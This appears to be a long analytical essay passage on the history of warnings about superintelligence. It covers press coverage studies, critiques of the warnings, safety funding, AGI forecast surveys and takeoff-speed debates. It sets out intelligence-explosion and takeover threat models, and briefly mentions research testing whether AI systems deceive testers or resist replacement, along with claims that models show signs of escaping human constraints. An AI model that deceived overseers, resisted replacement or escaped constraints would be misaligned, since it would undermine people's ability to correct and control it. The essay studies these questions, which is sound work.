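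The share of articles mentioning AI reached its lowest point in 1995 and began to rise sharply in late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout, and both kinds increased after 2009. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew.

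The rise began four years before Barrat's book and five before Bostrom's, so the popular warnings can't have started it. Fast and Horvitz suggest two possible causes: the revival of neural networks, and a front-page story about a 2009 meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where some had discussed limits on research. Horvitz had helped organise that discussion and later signed the open letter. The warnings may still have increased the fear of losing control of AI after 2013, but the study wasn't designed to separate their effect from that of better technology or of films such as *Ex Machina*.

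The study's figures for the fear of losing control of AI also come from a small sample. The workers marked only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, and a mention counted even if only one worker marked it. When the researchers checked this rule on military uses of AI, 81 percent of the marked paragraphs were about that topic. If loss of control had the same error rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph would have removed the errors on military uses but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases.

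Fast and Horvitz checked whether the trend went beyond one newspaper by training a program on the workers' labels and running it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015. Talk of losing control rose there as well. This supports the finding, but Reddit's users were not typical of the public, and The New York Times was more restrained than the Daily Mail. The evidence suggests that alarm was growing, although coverage remained mostly hopeful.

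### A religion for clever people

Maciej Cegłowski's October 2016 talk, published on Idle Words, contains the fullest criticism of the warnings as a social movement. He asks listeners to imagine visitors in robes and beads who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and who answer every question brilliantly. A listener who takes what he calls the inside view judges their arguments one by one and may end up convinced, while one who takes the outside view notices the robes and the remote compound and concludes that the group is a cult.

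He argued that belief in superintelligence looks like a religion from the outside. Believers who would never accept an existing God imagine building one that will know everything, be able to do anything, and may make people immortal or destroy them. They believe that time is short and that they need money. The story is also flattering to them, because in it a few brilliant programmers save the universe. Rao (2021) similarly complains in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* that clever people overestimate how much cleverness matters to the cosmos. A critic quoted in The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom also thought the subject was "really about religion".

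These observations describe some believers well, but they are weak evidence about machines. Nuclear war would also be an apocalypse, and physicists who warned about it also asked for money and felt important. The outside view also depends on which features an observer picks. Cegłowski picked immortality, talk of simulated universes and rich men who think they are Batman. He could equally have picked the open letter's signatories, who by then included many of the world's most accomplished AI researchers. Tegmark thought the list of signatories had made it hard to claim that the worriers didn't understand the subject, though signing a request for safety research didn't commit anyone to Bostrom's conclusions.

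Cegłowski's criticism of grandiosity is stronger. Someone who multiplies trillions of future lives by a tiny probability can make AI research outweigh malaria, war and hunger. Cegłowski, who was born in Poland, compared this with communism, under which shortages were supposedly necessary because the world had to be fixed first. The comparison damages arguments that rely on astronomical numbers, but Russell's argument about badly chosen objectives and the case for spending a few million dollars on research don't rely on them.

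Cegłowski also argued from the inside view, often in jokes. He suggested that a superintelligence without a body might fail to persuade people, just as Hawking, though much cleverer than a cat, could not have talked an unwilling one into a carrier. But Hawking and the cat shared no language, whereas AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and people routinely do what others ask by email. Cegłowski also said that his former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, mostly lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. This is a fair warning against assuming that every intelligent being is ambitious, though companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that pursue goals persistently.

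People still recommend the talk. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats the joke about the cat and Cegłowski's line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", but omits the words that follow, "given our current technology". The omission matters because the technology has changed, and researchers can now test whether AI systems deceive their testers or resist replacement, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research have done. Nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence.

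### Distraction and self-interest

Cegłowski's most lasting charge was that the warnings drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Physicists had once checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and he compared believers in superintelligence to physicists so absorbed in that calculation that they forgot they were also building nuclear weapons. Companies were collecting vast amounts of personal data and gaining power over people, he argued, while those in charge worried about superintelligence.

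Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. Across three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, and then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. Reading about catastrophe increased their worry about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms.

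The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and a frightening story uses it up. The New York Times data also count against it, since fears about jobs and about losing control grew together. But a survey participant can tick two boxes, while an editor with one front page, a foundation with one budget or a parliament with one free afternoon has to choose. The experiments don't cover these institutions or the people who run companies, whom Cegłowski was mainly talking about.

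Other critics suspect that the warnings serve the industry. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises its power, and strict safety rules may suit large companies that can afford to follow them. Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with freely available AI.

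The charge that warnings about AI serve the industry's interests fits the 2010s badly. Ng told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk was a distraction that could slow the field down, and compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, argued with Musk late into the night at a party in July 2015, and one of his main concerns was that "AI paranoia" would delay a wonderful digital future. Few people in the industry then seem to have thought that the warnings were good for it. The charge became more plausible in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their claims against independent evidence, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. Bostrom, Hawking and Good also gave warnings, and they had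 no AI products to sell.

### Grants, companies and the race

Musk nearly refused to pay for safety research. A week before the Puerto Rico conference, he told Tegmark that such research might create a false sense of security, letting reckless developers press ahead while merely professing concern for safety. By the end of the day he had offered $5 million over three years, and then suggested making it $10 million. About three hundred teams applied, requesting roughly $100 million in total. A panel of researchers chose thirty-seven of them, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian charity, provided extra money for the grants.

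These grants are the clearest practical effect of the warnings, because the money can be traced from a reader of Bostrom's book to named research teams. Before then, according to Tegmark, government agencies had given AI safety research essentially no support. Over the next two years researchers published scores of technical papers and held dozens of workshops, some with grant money and a growing number without it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, joked that the meetings had become boring, so the field must be established. Tegmark ran the programme and had reason to judge it favourably, but the field's later growth supports his account. By the 2020s the leading AI companies had safety teams, and several governments had set up institutes to test AI systems.

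In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where attendees voted on a list of principles. The institute kept only those that at least 90 percent supported. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that AI systems able to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The list therefore included Good's feedback loop, whereas a letter two years earlier had mentioned only pitfalls. More than a thousand AI researchers signed the list, though the principles had no means of enforcement.

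The warnings also helped create companies. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he told Musk in an email that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In December they and others launched OpenAI as a non-profit, with pledges of a billion dollars. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the January letter as a Google researcher, became its research director. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety founded Anthropic.

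By 2016, Cegłowski had warned that people who believe a superintelligence will take over the world may feel justified in trying to do so first, and he named Altman as his favourite example. Others have since argued that the warnings sped up the race they were meant to prevent. Altman supplied evidence for this in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

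The AI race also had causes other than the warnings. Google bought DeepMind for about $650 million in January 2014, before Bostrom's book or any of the famous warnings from Musk and Hawking. That May, four scientists writing in The Independent were already describing "an IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments". Neural networks had begun to work well, and companies would have spent money on them regardless of the warnings. The warnings probably affected who took part in the race more than whether it happened. OpenAI may have brought the race forward by some years, since its release of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed larger companies to move faster, but nobody can say how long Google would otherwise have waited.

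Musk has both urged restraint in AI development and taken part in it. Fortune (2023) reported that he and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers who called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. The leading companies did not pause, and within four months Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI.

### Who gives the warning now

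Journalists can no longer object, as they could in 2015, that the loudest voices come from outside the field. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he and Bengio co-wrote the 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues on what would follow if AI took over AI research. The Future of Life Institute has also dropped its mild language. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it, about twelve times as many as signed the institute's 2015 letter about AI's pitfalls.

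The argument has also reached governments. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. US President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

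## When human-level AI was expected

The arrival premise has no date attached. Most of its defenders supplied dates anyway, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In 1965 Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. This was much bolder than his 1959 forecast, which had allowed a century for a merely useful artificial brain. The 1965 forecast was wrong, since in 2000 a computer could beat the world chess champion but no program could hold a sensible conversation.

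In 1993, Vinge quoted Good's forecast, which had seven years left to run, and added his own. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived "before 2005 or after 2030". He gave calendar years because enthusiasts had been promising such machines within thirty years for thirty years, and a forecast whose deadline keeps moving can't be proved wrong. It is still hard to judge whether his forecast has come true, because one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was people working so closely with computers that the pair could count as superhumanly intelligent. A mathematician who proves theorems with an AI system in 2026 might already meet that description. If only a machine working alone counts, the forecast has four years left.

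The best-known dates are Kurzweil's, who predicted a machine that passes the Turing test in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. (In the test, judges hold typed conversations with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which.) AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs how he got to 2045 in his 2005 book. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second by the early 2030s, when the world would be spending a trillion dollars a year on computing. That would buy a billion $1,000 machines, which together would do 10²⁶ calculations a second, his estimate for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much. Each year's new computers would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he called that the singularity.

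AI Impacts objects that nothing in the calculation explains the figure of a billion. The singularity would come in the early 2030s if matching all human brains were enough, and a few years later if the threshold were a thousand times human capacity.

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 depended on software as well as hardware. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, since the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year. Developers instead built capable AI systems by training large networks on text, so if a machine passes the test by 2029, he will have been right partly by luck.

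Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, with the proceeds going to a charity of the winner's choice. Under the rules, set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), each judge interviews each candidate for two hours, which makes the test much stricter than the five-minute chats in which language models have fooled people. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil kept both his predicted dates and said that most people now expected a machine to pass sooner. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning.

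### Who answered the surveys

The popular works of the 2010s also relied on polls. Barrat ran one with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel at a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), where about sixty people answered. Urban reported that 42 percent expected AGI by 2030, another 25 percent by 2050, 20 percent by 2100 and 10 percent later still, while 2 percent said never. Most people who go to a conference on building AGI believe it can be built, so the poll is better evidence of that community's views than of whether or when AGI will arrive.

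Müller and Bostrom (2016) sought a wider range of respondents for the survey that Urban used, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to four groups and asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of this happening.

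| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 2040 |

Overall, the median years by which respondents expected human-level AI were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. The average year for a 50 percent chance was much later, 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a few very late dates raise an average without moving the median.

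The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, more than any other group, and their median of 2040 was also the overall median. Every other group's median was eight or ten years later. Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether people who hadn't replied expected later dates, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them and got three more answers. The two from the most-cited authors were earlier than that group's median, but three answers are too few to show what the other non-respondents expected.

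Older polls give a better idea of how much the answers depend on who is asked. At a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College, fifty years after a workshop there launched AI as a field, 123 people answered a question about when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said in more than fifty years, and 41 percent said never. In 2011, 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence gave a median estimate of 2050. The two questions weren't identical, but the difference in respondents probably explains more of such a large gap. Donald Michie published the most accurate of these polls in 1973. The most common answer among the 67 British and American computer scientists he polled was more than fifty years, which has turned out to be right.

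For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala instead collected 95 individual forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the field's early years. Over a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the forecast was made. If people in 1970 and people in 2010 both predict that it is twenty years away, at least one group isn't learning much from the evidence. Müller and Bostrom knew of this pattern, and the median forecast in their own survey was 27 years away. They wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions, but popular press reports of their figures rarely included this caution.

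Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, and many writers repeated the claim. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The clustering doesn't depend on that error.

### How the dates moved

Grace later ran the largest surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that people with strong opinions about it wouldn't be more likely to respond. They defined human-level AI far more strictly than the earlier survey had, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,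 Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two later rounds. The dates below are the years by which the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved by one year over six years, then by thirteen years over the next fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. Large language models had already existed for several years by the summer of 2022, but they had hardly changed the forecasts of people publishing at the field's best conferences.

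The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to take over every job. But respondents in 2023 expected the full automation of jobs 69 years after machines could beat people at every task. Grace and colleagues don't know why, though respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before answering the question about jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder.

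The wording of the question had a large effect, though it should have made no difference. When the researchers asked in which year the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 percent, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they asked how likely it was within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50, the answers implied 34 years. Wording therefore had a larger effect than the arrival of ChatGPT. But it can't explain the thirteen-year move between the surveys, because the researchers used both wordings in both.

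Forecasts also varied by region. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to be better than humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74. Respondents from every region thought machines would be able to replace surgeons decades before they could replace AI researchers.

Forecasts of particular achievements have been wrong in both directions. In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and drive a lorry by 2027. ChatGPT could write such an essay years before 2026. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics around 2050, about twenty years after it wrote a bestselling novel. AI systems solved several such problems in 2026.

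Since 2023, forecasters have predicted even earlier dates. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date for AGI on Metaculus fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. The 2025 median was only six years away, while many of the forecasts Armstrong and Sotala studied clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. Excitement may explain some of this change, but the same change would be expected if forecasters had started responding to evidence. Sarma and colleagues found the same movement in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. They also note that hardly any AGI forecasts have come due, so there is no good record for judging the forecasters.

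### The sceptics' dates

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a sceptic who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Eighty (41 percent) replied. None said within ten years, 7.5 percent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

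The response rate was respectable, but the answer choices were too broad to show much about when respondents expected superintelligence. "More than 25 years" meant any time after 2041, so someone who expected AGI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2060, as Urban did, would have chosen the same answer as someone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000. Etzioni also didn't ask whether superintelligence was a threat, which people could believe even if they thought it was forty years away.

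Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars contains no date, so nobody can score it as a forecast. It did imply that the problem was too distant for anyone to do useful work on it yet. That implication now looks wrong, since AI companies study deception and unwanted actions in models they already sell.

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, AI, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He expected no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He didn't expect to live to see a robot that understood its own existence, or other people's, as a six-year-old does. In Martin Ford's book of interviews *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Brooks gave 2200 as the year by which he saw an even chance of AGI. His was the latest date anyone in the book gave, and Ray Kurzweil's,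 2029, was the earliest.

Brooks was right that self-driving cars would spread far more slowly than their makers promised. His predictions about minds are harder to judge. A prediction of "not before 2048" could be proved wrong sooner but can't be confirmed until 2048, and people would argue about whether any given machine understood itself as a child does. He also expected that between 2023 and 2027 the field would agree on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), but the next big thing in those years was more deep learning.

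In a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that he knew of no reason why superhuman AI was impossible, but that for all he knew it might take thousands of years. He repeated this when Yudkowsky expressed disbelief. In a December 2023 blog post, *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson wrote that he went over this error every day.

In his defence, Aaronson argued that Yudkowsky had expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to intelligence, but progress came instead from making neural networks bigger, which neither of them had foreseen. Kurzweil had come closest, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson found it hard to believe he had a sound method. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle from which he could have predicted what happened. He did change his mind once he saw the evidence, and took a two-year position at OpenAI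 to work on safety.

He blamed himself for putting the burden of proof only on those who expected dramatic change. He concluded that people must "never use radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to the guess that everything will stay much as it is.

Aaronson had said that his uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive was "in the exponent", meaning that he didn't know even roughly how many zeros the number of years would have. Suppose somebody in 2009 thought it equally likely to arrive in 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. That person should have given human-level AI a 25 percent chance by 2019 and a 50 percent chance by 2109, and so would have had reason to start preparing despite not knowing the date.

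The replies under the post give some good evidence of how hard such forecasting is. Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Russell, found some of Kurzweil's forecasts wildly optimistic but admitted that Kurzweil's record was better than his own. Another reader, Mark Srednicki, had seen nothing to suggest that even human-level AI was close. He noted that ChatGPT hadn't learned to multiply, and he wanted to see an AI start from basic facts and rediscover the elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, three years later, in December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open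 for decades. This differed from Srednicki's test in that the problem had no known solution to rediscover.

### Grading the forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI later compared the median answers with what happened. The 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers and had found the survey through the site's newsletter and social media. Half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030, seventeen years earlier than the researchers in the 2023 survey expected.

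| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (everyday tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
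| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the test scores well. This is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best scores to 24 percent on FrontierMath and 72 percent on SWE-bench before some of them answered. They did worse on questions outside the tests, underestimating revenue by almost half and greatly overestimating public concern.

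Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted more progress on the tests than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate, so the comparison doesn't show whose arrival date is right. Two people can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, if one thinks high scores mean machines are close to doing real jobs and the other doesn't.

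*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, made more ambitious claims. In it, a leading company automates all its programming in early 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, the forecasters had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast. They judged most of their descriptions to be on track, including that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that programmers would be the first to adopt them.

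The best-known forecast of fast progress was too fast for its first year, by months rather than decades. The forecasters graded it themselves and may have been lenient, especially about descriptions, but the main result went against them and they changed their dates. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the events it placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, then expected full automation of programming in 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

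More cautious experts have made larger errors by underestimating progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on a panel expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the level forecast for 2030, scoring 33 percent on one recent batch of the problems. The problems change every few months, so a later batch may be harder.

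The same panel has also had the familiar problem with question wording. The institute reported that its experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the experts had actually been asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23 percent of colleagues to call it rapid, would also have answered 23 percent.

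### Has it arrived?

The leading public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When that tier opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, while general physicians with reference books correctly diagnosed 36 percent.

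The same models have failings that would worry an employer. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that when GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59 percent of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. Models are also poor judges of research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had them choose the better of two proposals for safety research, and the best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other people in the field. Nearly all the impressive results come from work done on a computer, so they are not evidence that a machine can rewire a house or look after a patient.

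Whether human-level AI has arrived therefore depends on what each forecaster was waiting for.

| Forecaster | What had to arrive | Date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine far better than anyone at every intellectual activity | Before 2000, more likely than not | No |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 | Arguable, if people working with AI count |
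| Kurzweil | A machine that passes a long Turing test | 2029 | Likely on time |
| Müller and Bostrom | A machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 (even odds) | Arguable for office work, but not for physical work |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 (even odds) | No |

Müller and Bostrom noticed soon after using their definition that they hadn't said whether "most professions" meant most of the occupations on a list or the ones in which most people work. A list of occupations has many entries for specialised office jobs that employ few people, while millions of people work as cleaners, carers and drivers. AI could master most of the listed occupations years before it could do the jobs most people have, so respondents who expected the same progress would have given different dates if they read the phrase differently.

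The requirement that machines be better at every task has the opposite problem. The date depends entirely on whichever task proves hardest to automate, so machines could do most of the world's work and still not qualify because they couldn't do dentistry, for example. This is the wrong threshold for the intelligence explosion argument, because Good's loop requires only a machine that is good at designing AI. Such a machine could arrive well before human-level AI by the strict definition, or after the point at which most people would say that AGI was already here.

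## How fast the takeoff was expected to be

### Bostrom's three classes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted possible takeoffs into three classes by how long they would last.

| Class | Duration | What people could do |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Little beyond carrying out plans they had made in advance |
| Moderate | Months or years | Respond with the institutions and systems they already had |
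| Slow | Decades or centuries | Train experts, try several approaches, negotiate treaties |

Nick Bostrom defined the takeoff as starting when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has access to the usual books and computers. It ends when the machine reaches "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined ability of everyone alive. This is much harder to reach than superintelligence in the usual sense, so a machine could surpass every individual scientist and still be partway through its takeoff.

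Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable and expected a takeoff to be explosive. He conceded that change as quick as a moderate or fast takeoff had no precedent "outside myth and religion", since even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He didn't say which of the two was likelier. Barrat's two-day takeoff and Urban's ninety-minute one are both fast, so readers of the popular works saw mainly the extreme end of the range.

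His main reason was that a new human-level AI would probably be easy to improve, for example by adding computers or having it read the internet. If it ran on a personal computer, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times as much computing power. Money and researchers would also pour into the project, and eventually the AI would do most of the work of improving itself.

Steady progress could also look like a jump. Suppose a program has a specialised part that always scores 60 on a test and a general reasoning part that scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 in successive years. If the program gives whichever answer is better, its score stays at 60 for three years and then rises to 80 and 100, although the general part improved at the same rate throughout.

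Developers have since used up many of the easy improvements on the way to human-level AI. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* foresaw this for hardware, asking why a project would have left extra computers unused if they were cheap and helpful. Developers now train their models in some of the world's largest data centres, and Bostrom noted that a program already running on a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up. The same participant also objected that promising projects attract more effort all the time without growing to rival the rest of the world. Bostrom's remaining case rests mostly on the prospect of AI doing its own research, which nobody could test in 2014.

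### One project or a whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a long series of blog posts whether one AI project could leap ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of the world within weeks or hours. Hanson expected many projects to improve together, each relying on the others' advances.

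Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the better versions to itself and use them to make even better ones, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked why anyone who would reject this plan should believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

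The closest real case to a fast takeoff that Robin Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without gaining a dominant position. Hanson concluded that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

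Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was incomplete because the tools did not change their users' brains. Writing and science had also changed what people could do without redesigning the brain. An AI that understood its own design could improve the part of itself that made the improvements, so he saw little reason to expect its growth to resemble past economic growth.

Hanson counted three great jumps in the growth rate, which came with the first humans, farming and industry, and argued that being first had mattered less in the later ones. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to industry but didn't take over the world. Hanson thought this was because information leaked much more easily by then.

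When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, they disagreed about whether a mind's power comes mainly from its design, as Yudkowsky thought, or from its content. Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, yet nothing a chimpanzee learns gives it a place in the human economy. He guessed that about ten more deep insights into intelligence might be enough for a small team to build what he called "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson compared a mind to a city. He argued that New York is powerful because it is full of people doing particular things, and that a better-planned city in the desert would attract few of them. Likewise, he thought an AI would need a vast amount of existing human knowledge.

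Later AI systems partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is fairly simple, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a few insights would produce large advances. But a transformer is useless until developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, which is the kind of thing Hanson meant by content. On whether one project would pull far ahead of the others, the evidence so far favours Hanson. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, engineers carry ideas from one employer to the next, and several companies now sell models of similar ability. Hanson had considered the basement scenario unlikely but not impossible, and was glad that somebody was working on it.

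Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that Hanson had predicted machine intelligence would make the world economy double every one to twelve months. Doubling every month would make the economy about four thousand times larger in a year. Their disagreement was largely about whether the growth would happen in one machine or across a whole economy.

*Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services. One might translate documents, another design chips, and a third write and test the code for new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, including AI research, without any single system having self-improvement as a goal. Recursive self-improvement could still be fast in Drexler's model, but it would happen across an industry. As he expected, companies now rent AI out by the task, but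 they mostly use a few very general models, which is closer to what his opponents imagined.

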